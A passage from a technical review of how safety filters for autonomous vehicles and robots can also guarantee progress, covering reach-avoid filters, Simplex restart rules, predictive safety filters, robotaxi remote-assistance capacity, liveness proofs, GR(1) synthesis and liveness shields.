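To deal with these errors, Hsu and colleagues ignore the predicted value and use only the learned policy. The filter simulates each proposed command followed by the learned policy, and accepts the command if the simulated run reaches the goal safely. Otherwise, the learned policy drives. With an accurate simulator, this brings the false-success rate to zero by construction.

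A simulation that includes another driver is harder to trust. In the two-car game, the first car beat the learned pursuer from some of the sampled states. It lost from 33% of those states when the pursuer instead used the best of about 59,000 sequences of moves. The learned pursuer was not the worst possible opponent, so a successful run against it did not guarantee success against other pursuers.

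The check also doesn't guarantee progress, because the set has no deadline. The simple cars in these tests move at constant speed, but a vehicle that can stop could stay parked forever on a clear road. In every cycle, the simulated run would reach the goal, so the filter would accept another command to stay put. A shuttle parked all day would keep passing a test of whether it can arrive within 60 seconds from now, but it would eventually fail a test of whether it can arrive by 12:01 p.m. To force arrival, the filter must count down the time left, as the liveness filter of Borquez and colleagues does.

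*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to systems with random behaviour. It replaces the yes-or-no answer with a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely. An operator could then require a probability of at least 99%, for example, but would have to accept that some trips fail.

### Reach-avoid control in 2026

A simulated spacecraft shows the effect of adding a goal. Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, extend the calculation to systems that switch between modes, such as walking and crawling. With a safety filter around a nominal policy that does nothing, the spacecraft avoided every obstacle but had no destination. They then computed the reach-avoid set for docking with a satellite within 780 seconds. From two starting states inside this set, the resulting strategy avoided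 the same obstacles and docked.

They also used the method to plan for a four-legged robot on a course with poles, a slope, a low overhang and a slippery patch. The planner used only four variables, for position, heading and speed, on a grid of 980,000 points. The advance calculation took about seven hours, and the robot could then look up each command in about a millisecond. The robot needed a map of the course, and a motion-capture system supplied its position.

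Accounting for traffic would take far more computation. The work grows in proportion to the number of grid points, and adding one other car with four variables of its own would multiply that number by 980,000. On the same computer, the seven-hour computation would then take almost 800 years.

In both examples, the reach-avoid strategy controlled the whole trip. Lishkova, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Contingencies*, turn the calculation into a filter that changes the nominal command as little as possible. One constraint keeps the vehicle in the reach-avoid set for the time left before the deadline. Others keep a chosen number of alternative targets within reach. A driverless taxi could use this filter to head for its destination while always keeping a lay-by within reach, so that a fault would not leave it in the middle lane of an overpass.

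In one simulation, the filter first keeps two of three targets within reach, changes its main target after half a second, and later keeps all three within reach. The vehicle avoids the obstacles with the filter but not with the nominal controller alone.

Their proof assumes that the value function is smooth, which they acknowledge is generally untrue. A value function can have a kink where two routes are equally good, such as directly behind an obstacle. The robot in the earlier example got stuck there, so the proof does not cover a place where progress is already difficult. They leave a rigorous treatment to future work.

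Some safety filters make progress more likely without guaranteeing it. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a robot has to get down a narrow hallway with a moving obstacle and a side pocket where it can wait. Two filters, Backup CBF and model predictive shielding, sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, and it never reached the goal. The nominal controller was in control for 28.8% of the steps under Backup CBF and 55.3% under model predictive shielding. Under a third filter, gatekeeper, it was in control for 87.5% of the steps, and the robot reached the goal.

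The likely reason is how far ahead each filter checks the nominal plan. Gatekeeper approved about 6 seconds of nominal driving before a possible retreat, compared with 0.06 seconds for model predictive shielding. Six seconds can be enough to show that the robot will get past the obstacle. Still, the results are averages over only five trials, and gatekeeper would not have moved a robot whose nominal controller kept it stationary.

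A guarantee that a system can reach some state in finite time also does not necessarily ensure progress. *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Turpin-Aguayo, Freire and Nicotra, 2026) presents a filter that treats a state as safe if the system can reach some resting point in a fixed time without breaking a constraint. A parked car is already at a resting point, so it can meet this condition without moving. The method certifies that the vehicle can always stop. In the paper's simulation, an F-16 reached the intended climb because that was the nominal controller's target.

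### When another driver can block the way

Guarantees against the worst-case disturbance are hard to obtain in traffic, because the disturbance includes the behavior of other road users. Suppose the shuttle is behind a cyclist in a lane too narrow for overtaking. If the disturbance model allows the cyclist to stop permanently, no strategy guarantees that the shuttle will arrive, so its state lies outside the reach-avoid set even though the cyclist will almost certainly keep riding.

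If the engineer assumes that the cyclist rides at 3 m/s or more, the state is back in the set. With the cyclist 20 metres ahead and a following distance of 5 metres, the shuttle can cover its 100 metres in under 30 seconds. The guarantee depends on that assumption, and if the cyclist stops, the shuttle will not arrive.

### Outside the set

When the vehicle is outside the reach-avoid set, the filter needs a rule for which requirement to relax. Designers usually relax the goal requirement. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) does this by adding a slack variable to the goal condition, as do the Lyapunov-barrier programs described earlier.

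The program may use slack even when it could meet both requirements. Lishkova and colleagues warn that slack can invalidate the guarantee of reaching the goal. Their own filter relaxes the goal constraint only outside the reach-avoid set, where the vehicle is no longer guaranteed to reach the goal safely in time.

A filter that drops the goal is just an ordinary safety filter. An engineer can relax the deadline instead. If the shuttle with the side street is still parked after 35 seconds, it cannot arrive within 60 seconds, but it can arrive within 65. A filter that drops the goal leaves the shuttle at the kerb, while one that moves the deadline to 65 seconds makes it leave immediately.

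## How does a vehicle get moving again after a filter has stopped it?

After stopping a vehicle, a filter needs a rule for handing control back to the driving software. The vehicle must be able to satisfy this rule from where it stopped, and the driving software must then do something different from what led to the stop. Early designs had no such automatic rule. Many later ones do, but a vehicle may still have to wait for a person who is busy with other vehicles.

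### A switch that worked in one direction

Many runtime filters follow the *Simplex architecture*, devised by Lui Sha and colleagues. In this switching filter, a *decision module* switches from the unverified nominal controller to the trusted fallback at the last moment when the fallback can still guarantee safety.

According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant for testing new controllers safely and updating control software on a running system. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that the early designs disabled a nominal controller after its first unrecoverable command, until somebody re-enabled it by hand. This rule makes sense in a test, because an engineer will want to find the fault before trying again. In a driverless taxi whose fallback only brakes, the same rule ends the trip at the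 first intervention, and the safety proof allows this because it does not require control to return to the nominal controller.

### SOTER's return rule

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a framework for programming robots, added an explicit rule for switching back from the fallback to the main controller. The rule uses a safe set of states and a smaller set inside it, called the *safer* set. A decision module runs once every Δ seconds. It switches to the fallback if any possible commands could take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ seconds, and it returns control to the main controller once the robot is in the safer set.

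- The fallback never lets the robot leave the safe set.
- From every safe state, the fallback brings the robot into the safer set after some finite time and keeps it there for at least Δ.
- From the safer set, no commands can take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ.

The middle condition is a liveness property, and Desai and colleagues note that their safety theorem does not need it. Without it, a drone whose fallback hovers beside a wall forever could still meet the other two conditions. The last condition ensures that the nominal controller keeps control for at least Δ before the fallback can take over again.

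Desai and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated drone that patrolled a city for 104 hours. The nominal controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. A fallback took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times. The drone also crashed 34 times when the decision module had switched to the fallback but the computer did not run it in time. They expect a real-time operating system to prevent these crashes. On one short course, the drone took 24 seconds with the fallback alone, 14 seconds with switching, and 10 seconds with the nominal controller alone, which could let the drone crash. All the obstacles were stationary and known in advance, which makes returning control to the nominal controller much easier than it would be in traffic.

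The 96% figure measures which controller is in charge, not whether the drone makes progress. If the nominal controller steers the drone toward the same wall each time it regains control, the fallback can keep pulling the drone back, and this cycle can repeat forever with all three conditions satisfied.

The return may also depend on outside help. A separate SOTER module lands the drone when its battery runs low and resumes the mission only when the charge exceeds 85%. The liveness condition therefore holds only if someone or something recharges the drone after it lands.

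### Control that flips back and forth

Suppose a car follows a lorry that drives at 10 m/s. The car's nominal controller drives at 12 m/s and its fallback at 8 m/s. For simplicity, we assume the car changes speed instantly. The filter checks the gap ten times a second and switches to the fallback when the gap falls below 20 metres.

If the nominal controller may resume as soon as the gap is back to 20 metres, it gains or loses control in every cycle. The gap shrinks by 0.2 metres in one cycle and grows by 0.2 metres in the next, and the car jerks between two speeds. If the nominal controller may resume only at 30 metres, the gap takes 5 seconds to grow from 20 to 30 metres and 5 seconds to shrink back. Using separate thresholds for leaving and resuming nominal control is called *hysteresis*. It makes the ride smoother, but the car still averages 10 m/s behind the lorry.

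Designers create the separation in several ways. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses a quadratic function V that measures how far the system is from a resting point. The fallback's region ends where V = c, and the nominal controller may resume only when V ≤ αc, with α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.25, for example, the system must return to within half the distance from the resting point to the edge.

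*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a *dwell time*, a minimum period for which the fallback must stay in control. After that, the nominal controller may resume if its next command keeps the robot in the safe region. The paper applies this to a delivery robot on a pavement 2 metres wide. The fallback is a conventional path-following controller, so the robot can keep moving along its route while the fallback is in charge, and there is much less need to switch back quickly.

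### A restart rule that the car cannot meet

Hysteresis works behind the moving lorry because the fallback can widen the gap by slowing down, which is impossible behind a parked van.

Suppose a car approaches a parked van at 10 m/s. Its fallback brakes at 5 m/s², as late as it can while still leaving 2 metres of clearance, so the car starts braking 12 metres from the van and stops 2 metres behind it. The restart rule lets the car move only if it has at least 5 metres of clearance, so the car stays stopped until the van moves away.

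| Change to the design | Result | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | The car waits until the van leaves | – |
| The fallback may reverse at 0.5 m/s | The clearance reaches 5 metres after 6 seconds | 3 metres of free road behind the car |
| The fallback stops 5 metres short | The car meets the restart rule as soon as it has stopped | Braking from 15 metres away instead of 12 |
| The restart rule checks the proposed path instead of the clearance | The car can pull out from 2 metres away | A nominal controller that proposes a path around the van |

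If another car has stopped 1 metre behind, the vehicle can't reverse far enough to get 3 metres of clearance from the van, so it remains stuck. Even with enough room, reversing helps only if the nominal controller then steers around the van. If it drives straight ahead again, the fallback stops the vehicle 2 metres from the van and reverses it 3 metres, and the cycle repeats.

An engineer can find the original trap before the car drives by checking SOTER's liveness condition. A car stopped 2 metres from the van is in a safe state, but a fallback that can only brake never increases that distance to 5 metres.

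The rover simulated by Phan and colleagues has a similar difference between its thresholds. With their settings, it can stop 21 centimetres from an obstacle, but its neural network may resume control only when every obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away. The rover can get moving again because its fallback, after stopping, picks a safe direction at random, turns the rover on the spot and drives it that way until it has enough clearance or has to brake again.

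This would not always be enough. In a corridor 1.5 metres wide, a rover 20 centimetres across never has more than 65 centimetres of clearance on both sides at once. The neural network could drive down the middle without triggering the fallback, but after a takeover it could not regain control until the fallback's random driving had brought the rover out of the corridor.

The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and was in control for 70,974 time steps in total, or about 16 seconds per affected run. That is longer than an average run of the neural network alone, which took about 14 seconds. Phan and colleagues do not report the fallback's share of the total time, but it was roughly 5% if the 10,000 runs were about as long as those in their separate test of the neural network.

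On real roads, a car sometimes also cannot meet the rules for restarting without help. Waymo's cars are not allowed to drive with a door open, and they cannot close a door that a passenger has left open. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* reports that the car plays a message asking passers-by to shut the door, or Waymo pays a tow-truck driver more than $20 to do it.

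### Making the same mistake less often

To reduce repeated takeovers, Phan and colleagues retrained the neural network while the fallback drove. The program simulated what the network would have done and penalised commands that would have triggered a takeover. The researchers then tested the network without the fallback from the same 1,000 starting positions.

| Retraining updates | Runs that reached the target | Runs that would have triggered a takeover | Runs that ran out of time |
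|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 865 | 100 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 872 | 79 | 49 |
| 50,000 | 907 | 43 | 50 |
| 71,000 | 970 | 8 | 22 |

For a while, the network became safer but ran out of time more often. An engineer who counted only takeovers would have missed this.

Phan and colleagues also propose a return rule that does not use distance. The decision module simulates the nominal controller for a set number of steps and returns control if no takeover would occur in that time. Behind the van, this rule would reject a controller that drives straight ahead, but would accept one that steers out from 2 metres away or one that keeps the car parked.

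### Storing a plan and checking the next one

*Black-Box Simplex* does not need a verified fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the decision module always stores a sequence of commands it has already checked. In each cycle, a second controller takes the nominal command and adds further commands meant to bring the vehicle to safety. The decision module accepts the new sequence only if it is safe at every step and remains safe when the last command repeats forever. Otherwise, the system carries out the next stored command. A rejection does not affect the next proposal, so the nominal controller regains control as soon as one of its commands passes.

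A decision module that rejected every nominal command would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second property, *transparency*. The nominal controller stays in control throughout if each of its commands leaves a safe way out and both the second controller and the decision module always find it. The theorem does not cover a nominal controller that makes mistakes, and it does not show that a good one reaches its destination.

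In one simulation, 12 robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The decision module rejected 10 proposals, and all the robots still reached their targets without colliding. Mehmood and colleagues do not report how much of the time the robots ran on stored commands. In another test, they deliberately did not return control after a rejection, and the stored commands kept seven robots safe by sending them out of the circle, away from their task.

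A *predictive safety filter* combines planning and checking in one optimisation. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes the basic version, which does the following in each cycle.

1. It looks for a plan of N steps that respects all constraints and ends in a *terminal set*, where a simple controller can keep the vehicle safe from then on. Among these plans, it picks one whose first command is as close as possible to the nominal command. It sends that command and keeps the rest as a backup.
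2. If no such plan exists, it plans again with a shorter horizon, which ends when the last full plan would have ended. If the model is accurate, the remainder of the stored plan is always one solution.
3. If it finds no new full plan for N steps, the vehicle has reached the terminal set and the simple controller takes over.

The terminal set in these filters has to be invariant (*A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, 2026). For a car, it could contain every state in which the car is stopped in a permitted place.

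After the car has stopped there, the filter still searches for a full plan in every cycle, and standing still is always one such plan. For the car to set off, the nominal controller must command it to move, and the filter must find a plan that begins with this movement and returns to the terminal set within N steps. The filter requires no fixed clearance, so a car 2 metres behind the van can start if the plan is safe.

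However, a short horizon can block the car just as the missing clearance did. Suppose the car needs 20 metres to pass the van and return to its lane, accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s². Covering that distance from standstill to standstill takes 5.3 seconds. With a 4-second horizon, the car can cover only about 11 metres, so any plan to overtake would end beside the van in the oncoming lane. If the terminal set excludes stopping there, the filter lets the car move out to the lane marking but no further. A 6-second horizon would let it overtake, provided the road is clear.

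A small measurement error can make the filter reject even the plan to stand still. If the filter requires a clearance of 2 metres and the sensors measure 1.9, the car already violates the constraint, so the filter rejects every plan that starts there. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem that permits violations at a penalty, always has a solution, and steers the system back to a state where the original problem can be solved. This would work for the car behind the van only if the car may reverse.

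*Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) goes further towards progress by adding guarantees of convergence, for instance to a reference trajectory in a driver-assistance system. For a taxi, this guarantee would amount to progress only if the reference trajectory led to the destination.

### When a person must approve the restart

A vehicle that has reached a minimal risk condition may also need permission to leave it. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) compares the rules. Under EU law, a fully automated vehicle may leave this condition only after its self-checks or an on-board or remote operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. The standard ISO 23793-1:2024 always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes. In Germany and Switzerland, a remote operator checks the manoeuvre the vehicle proposes and accepts it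 or chooses among several.

Requiring the cause of a stop to be gone before the car moves again can trap the car in the same way as the 5-metre rule. Kröger and Brettin list objects on the roadway among the possible causes. If a fallen tree stopped the car, the tree will still be there when the car finds a way around it, so the requirement would keep the car stopped. Kröger and Brettin also list a lost radio connection, which would prevent an empty car from asking a remote operator for confirmation.

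Researchers found no detailed rules for restarting a vehicle, particularly one that has only partly recovered. The operator has to weigh the risk of leaving it where it is against the risk of moving it, perhaps with incomplete information and while looking after several other vehicles.

An answer from remote staff does not always make a stopped car move. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that Waymo's cars can reject suggestions from remote staff. In rare cases staff could move a stopped car themselves, but Waymo told Congress that they had never done so on US roads. An argument that a stopped car will move again therefore needs at least three assumptions: somebody answers, the answer leads the nominal controller to propose a movement, and the filter accepts that movement.

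### If 3,000 cars ask at once

Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. These are the latest official figures found, and the fleet has probably grown since. In August, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the company was deploying cars in 15 US cities and that the number was still rising.

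Suppose every car asks one question at the same moment and each answer takes one minute. The handling time is purely illustrative. The last answer comes after

> 3,000 cars × 1 minute / 70 people ≈ 43 minutes

Cars wait about 22 minutes on average, including the time taken to answer. Only 140 cars get an answer within two minutes, so more than 95% would exceed the time limit in California's definition of a stoppage.

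The same staff would be ample on an ordinary day. Waymo's cars provide over 400,000 rides a week, or about 40 a minute. If each answer takes a minute, 70 people could handle nearly two questions per ride. Staffing based on average demand fails when a single cause leaves many cars needing help at once, as happened in the San Francisco power cut.

Repeated questions make this worse. Suppose each of the 829 cars in the area of that power cut sends a new question after every two minutes of driving. Even if all 70 people served only these cars, answering one question from each car would take almost 12 minutes. Each car would drive for two minutes, then wait about nine minutes for its turn and one more for the answer.

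It is hard to judge how close this is to real demand. Seven companies answered a senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often its staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

When remote assistance fails, someone has to go to the car. Jalopnik reports a tow-truck operator's complaint that finding a stranded Waymo can take 10 minutes to an hour because the company does not share the car's exact location.

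### What a car could do without asking

Doubling the staff only halves the 43 minutes. Reducing the number of questions can shorten them much further. One person can sometimes answer for many cars, as when Waymo marks a whole area as blacked out, and a car could get some permissions in advance.

A reasonable test for letting a stopped car take an action is whether the car can check that action with its own sensors and abort it safely at any moment.

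| Action | What limits the risk | When the car should still ask |
|---|---|---|
| Cross at a dark traffic light as at a four-way stop | The car can stop until other drivers have visibly given way | A police officer is directing traffic |
| Creep forward at 1 m/s | The car can stop within 10 centimetres | After a collision, when somebody may be under the car |
| Reverse a few metres | The car has just driven over this ground, and its rear sensors show that it is clear | A rear sensor is faulty |
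| Pull over to the kerb | The filter checks the whole path | The path crosses a fire hose or a police cordon |
| Pass an obstacle in the oncoming lane | The car can see far enough to finish or turn back | A bend or a parked lorry hides oncoming traffic |

Asking a person may still be worthwhile when an action passes this test. If the software misreads a scene, the filter may rely on the same wrong estimate, and every car in the fleet may make the same mistake. A person looking at the camera images provides a partly independent check, and dropping the question would remove that check from thousands of cars at once.

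One compromise is to limit how long the car waits for an answer. If nobody has responded to its request after 60 seconds, it may pull over to the nearest permitted place, provided the filter accepts the path. If the route to the kerb is clear, the car leaves the junction in little more than a minute, however many other cars are waiting. However, this doesn't get the passenger to the destination, and a car that is boxed in stays where it is.

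## How can progress be proved, and on what assumptions?

A proof of progress usually relies on a quantity, called a *ranking function* or *variant*, that measures how much of the trip is left. It cannot fall below zero, and it falls by at least a fixed amount in every round, so the vehicle must arrive after a limited number of rounds. Finding such a quantity is often easy, but stating when it falls is harder because that depends on other road users.

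### A car that covers one metre per cycle

A car is 200 metres from its stop, and its software works in cycles of 5 seconds. Its engineer has shown that the car advances at least 1 metre in every cycle when its lane stays clear throughout, and that it never rolls back in any other cycle.

After n clear cycles, the remaining distance is at most 200 − n metres, so the car arrives by the 200th clear cycle. Any bound on how long that takes depends on what the engineer assumes about the lane.

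| Assumption about the lane | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|
| Always clear | Arrival within 17 minutes |
| Blocked in at most 60 cycles in total | Arrival within 22 minutes |
| Clear for at least one cycle in every 24 | Arrival within 6 hours and 40 minutes |
| Always eventually clear for a whole cycle | Arrival, with no time limit |
| Always eventually clear for a moment | Nothing |

The last assumption is too weak because gaps of three seconds, however many there are, never give the car a clear cycle.

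The minimum step of 1 metre is essential. If the engineer had shown only that the remaining distance r falls in every clear cycle, the car could advance 1 metre in the first cycle, half a metre in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on, and never cover more than 2 of its 200 metres. A count of remaining waypoints doesn't have this problem, because a whole number that falls must fall by at least one.

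Detours complicate the argument because r increases when a closed road forces the car onto a longer route. The proof still works if the number of detours is limited and each new route is finite. Without a limit on detours, the car could keep starting new routes forever.

### Proofs for continuous motion

A car moves continuously between its decisions, so a complete proof has to cover the differential equations of its motion. *Differential dynamic logic* does this for systems that combine computer decisions with physical motion. Its two basic kinds of statement are that a condition holds after *every* possible run of the system, which suits safety, and that *at least one* run reaches the condition, which is the usual form for liveness.

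The continuous version of the ranking argument requires a minimum rate instead of a minimum step. *An Axiomatic Approach to Existence and Liveness for Differential Equations* (Tan and Platzer, 2020) derives a rule for a quantity p that starts below zero and must reach zero. If dp/dt is at least some constant ε > 0 while p is negative, then p reaches zero within −p(0)/ε seconds. For the car, p is minus the remaining distance, so a speed of at least 0.2 m/s covers the 200 m within 200/0.2 = 1,000 seconds, the same 17 minutes as before.

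The rule applies only if the equations have a solution for that long, a condition that is easy to miss. Suppose a model contains a car that is 2 metres from its goal and drives at 1 m/s, together with a second variable w that starts at 1 and obeys dw/dt = w². The solution is w = 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches one second. The model describes nothing after that, so we cannot use it to prove that the car arrives at two seconds. A real car would carry on, but the proof is about the model. Tan and Platzer therefore want engineers to prove that solutions last long enough instead of assuming it.

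A third difficulty is that the vehicle may reach the goal only by leaving its allowed region, for example by crossing a kerb.

Experts make mistakes with these conditions too. Tan and Platzer re-derived five published methods for proving liveness, and four needed a correction or an added condition. They also built their rules into KeYmaera X, a program that checks such proofs. About 1,500 lines of the new code search for proofs, and an error there cannot make the program accept an invalid proof. Only about 155 lines changed in the core that users have to trust.

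### A robot that can reach its goal

The most detailed application to vehicles is *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), a study of wheeled robots by Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues. They prove safety and progress separately, with different models. In the safety proofs, the robot drives on curved paths among obstacles that may move in any way up to a known maximum speed. The progress proofs cover only driving in straight lines.

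| Task | Other traffic | What they prove |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at a waypoint | None | At least one run reaches it, and no run overshoots |
| Cross a junction | One crossing vehicle with a minimum speed | At least one run gets across |
| Stop at a waypoint by a deadline | None | Every run is there when time is up |
| Cross a junction by a deadline | One crossing vehicle with a minimum speed | Every run is across when time is up |

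In the first task, the robot must stop inside a small region around the waypoint. It approaches at a speed of at most V, makes a decision at least every ε seconds and brakes at b. The region has to be longer than Vε + V²/(2b), or the robot might pass through it before it can stop. With V = 2 m/s, ε = 0.1 seconds and b = 5 m/s², this comes to 0.6 metres. The variant is the number of decision cycles the robot still needs at its current speed, and the proof shows that one cycle can always reduce this number by one.

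"At least one run" is a weak guarantee. The model always allows a stationary robot to stay where it is, so a robot that never sets off also follows the rules. The theorem shows that the safety rules leave the robot a way to reach its goal, but it doesn't show that the robot will get there.

In the version with a deadline, Mitsch and colleagues remove most of this freedom by requiring the robot to accelerate fully whenever it can do so without arriving too fast. If the robot starts from rest 100 metres from the edge of the region and accelerates at 2 m/s², the deadline must allow 1 second to reach the approach speed, 50 seconds to drive there, 0.4 seconds to stop and 0.1 seconds to react. Any deadline later than 51.5 seconds is enough.

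A statement about every run can also be vacuously true. If a model's rules left the controller with no permitted command, no run would last until the deadline, and "every run is at the waypoint when time is up" would be true because there were no such runs. Mitsch and colleagues therefore add the condition that at least one run succeeds. As printed, however, this condition requires only that the robot be in the region *if* time is up, which is already true at the start, before time is up. To rule out a vacuous proof, it would have to require a run in which time does run out.

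At the junction, the robot's progress depends on the other vehicle. If that vehicle stopped in the crossing forever, the task would be impossible, so the model gives it a minimum speed. If the other vehicle is 30 metres from the crossing and never drives slower than 1 m/s, it gets there within 30 seconds. A robot 25 metres from the crossing then needs just over 5 seconds more, so it is guaranteed to be across in a little over 35 seconds. If the minimum speed is only 0.1 m/s, the guaranteed time rises to more than five minutes, and without a minimum speed, crossing can't be guaranteed.

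The safety proofs need a maximum speed for others, while the progress proofs need a minimum. Mitsch and colleagues explain that some such restriction is unavoidable because an unrestricted obstacle could block the robot's path, wait for it to plan another, and then move to block that one too.

### Controllers built from promises

An engineer can use *reactive synthesis* to have a program construct a controller from the requirements, instead of designing one and then proving that it makes progress. The program treats the task as a game in which the environment and the controller take turns, and searches for a controller strategy that satisfies the requirements whatever the environment does.

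Since no strategy gets a shuttle through a junction that others block forever, the specification includes a promise by the environment:

> if the junction is always eventually clear, then the shuttle is always eventually at the far stop

A widely used format, GR(1), allows several promises on the left and several guarantees on the right. Its appeal is that computing time grows with the square of the size of the game, far more slowly than for temporal logic in general.

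An "if … then" specification is true whenever its first part is false, so the controller can also satisfy it by making the assumption about the environment false. If the shuttle drives into the junction and parks there, the junction is never clear again, and the specification is satisfied even if the shuttle never visits the far stop.

Synthesis programs do find such solutions. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, describe a maze with two rows of three cells, connected only through the middle. A robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. A second robot is assumed to keep visiting the other two, so it always eventually leaves the middle free. A sensible strategy is to wait until the other robot has passed and then go through. The synthesis tool slugs instead produced a strategy in which the first robot waits for the second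 to move to the upper row, drives to the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption is violated and the first robot counts as having met its specification. If the second robot delays at the start, the first stops in the middle passage, with the same result.

*Decomposing GR(1) Games with Singleton Liveness Guarantees for Efficient Synthesis* (2017) presents a method for speeding up synthesis. As a shortcut, if a strategy prevents the environment from meeting the assumptions made about it, the method accepts that strategy as a solution to the whole problem.

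### Keeping the promise possible

Majumdar and colleagues rule out the trap with a second requirement, called *non-conflictingness*. After any finite stretch of driving under the controller's strategy, the environment must still be able to satisfy all the assumptions made about it. The robot parked in the corner violates this requirement immediately, because the other robot can no longer reach that cell.

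A recording of one run is not enough to check this requirement. It might show that a junction stayed occupied for an hour, but not whether the other driver could have left. The synthesis program therefore has to examine every move the environment could have made. Majumdar and colleagues show that the computing time still grows only with the square of the game's size. If the environment satisfies the assumptions made about it whenever it can, their controller meets its guarantees.

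Careful wording can sometimes avoid the trap as well. Suppose the promise is that the junction is always eventually clear of *other* vehicles. A shuttle that parks in the junction keeps the others out, so the promise holds and the shuttle is still required to reach its stop. Such wording would not have helped in the maze, because the second robot promised to reach particular cells, and the first robot can always occupy one of them.

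In *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, Brenguier (2016) computes assumptions about the environment automatically, looking for the weakest ones that still allow a correct controller. These include assumptions that the environment can satisfy by itself and assumptions that refer only to the controller's inputs. Designers who write assumptions by hand often assume more than necessary, so the resulting controller works in fewer situations.

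Even a controller that never cheats may stop pursuing goals it could still achieve. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that must keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. If one door stays shut for good, this assumption fails, and a standard controller no longer has to clean any room, even those the robot can still enter.

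One remedy is to compute a separate strategy for every combination of doors that might keep opening, so ten doors need 1,024 strategies, and to choose among them while the robot runs. A monitor estimates how likely each door is to keep opening. The estimate converges to the right answer if the time between openings has some fixed limit, even an unknown one, although no finite observation can settle whether a door will keep opening. The robot picks strategies at random according to these estimates, and with probability one it ends up using the best strategy for the doors that do keep opening. This took a few hundred steps in the benchmarks, though in theory it could take exponentially long.

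Another assumption is that the robot's actions do not affect which doors keep opening, as long as the robot does not make any promise impossible to keep. This may hold for doors in a flat, but it is the doubtful assumption for traffic, because drivers can learn to push in front of a hesitant car.

### Supervisors that keep the finish within reach

Control engineers developed a similar safeguard in *supervisory control theory*, which deals with systems that change state through separate events, such as "gate opens" or "vehicle enters bay". A supervisor observes the events and disables some of them, much as a runtime filter blocks commands. The designer marks the states in which a task is complete. A supervisor is *non-blocking* if every sequence of events that it permits is the beginning of some sequence that ends in a marked state. *Reactive Supervisory Control of Open Discrete-event Systems*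 (2018) writes this condition, for a system P under a supervisor S, as

> all beginnings of L_m(S/P) = L(S/P)

where L contains everything the supervised system can do and L_m only what completes the task.

Suppose a delivery robot can enter a yard whose exit gate opens only from the outside. The yard contains nothing to hit, so a safety filter would let the robot in. A non-blocking supervisor would disable "enter yard" because the robot could not complete a delivery after entering.

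Non-blocking means that arrival always remains possible. This excludes dead ends but does not make the robot finish. A robot that circles the block forever, with an open turning to its destination on every lap, is still non-blocking. Majumdar and colleagues impose the same kind of condition on behalf of the environment. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) shows that designing a supervisor for a system that runs forever reduces to a type of synthesis game in which the controller must leave its opponent able to succeed.

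### Shields that force the next step

Learned driving software often chooses among actions with certain probabilities. A *shield* is a runtime filter for such choices, and most shields enforce only safety. The shield in *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) also enforces liveness. The limit on monitors that can only halt a program does not apply to this shield, because it can make the software choose a different action.

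Before the system runs, a program analyses a graph of the states and the possible moves between them, and sorts some of the actions into three groups.

- *Unsafe* actions must never occur.
- *Co-live* actions may occur only a limited number of times, for example leaving the region where the task can be completed.
- *Live groups* contain actions that make progress. If the system keeps returning to states where such an action is available, it must keep taking one.

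The shield sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and lowers the probability of a co-live action each time the system takes it. For each live group, it counts how often the system could have made progress but did not. It adds γ times this count to the weight of the progress actions, and the operator can change γ at any time. It then rescales the weights to add up to one and removes any action with a probability at or below a threshold θ.

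Suppose the road is clear, but a learned policy at a kerb waits with probability 0.99 and sets off with probability 0.01. With γ = 0.1, the weight of setting off after n refusals is 0.01 + 0.1n, so after ten refusals the car is about as likely to go as to wait. With θ = 0.1, the shield removes waiting after 89 refusals, and the car has to go. With γ = 1 and the same θ, it has to go after nine. This is another ranking argument, in which the number of refusals left before the car has to go falls by one at every decision.

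Anand and colleagues tested the shield on 383 small grid worlds, in which a robot collected rewards in one region but also had to keep visiting another. They compared the shielded robot with one whose policy had some randomness added. The randomized robot would visit every reachable cell infinitely often with probability one, so in theory it already met the liveness requirement, but it reached the required region by wandering and visited it rarely. For a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited that region much more often. Raising γ increased the visits further but reduced the reward.

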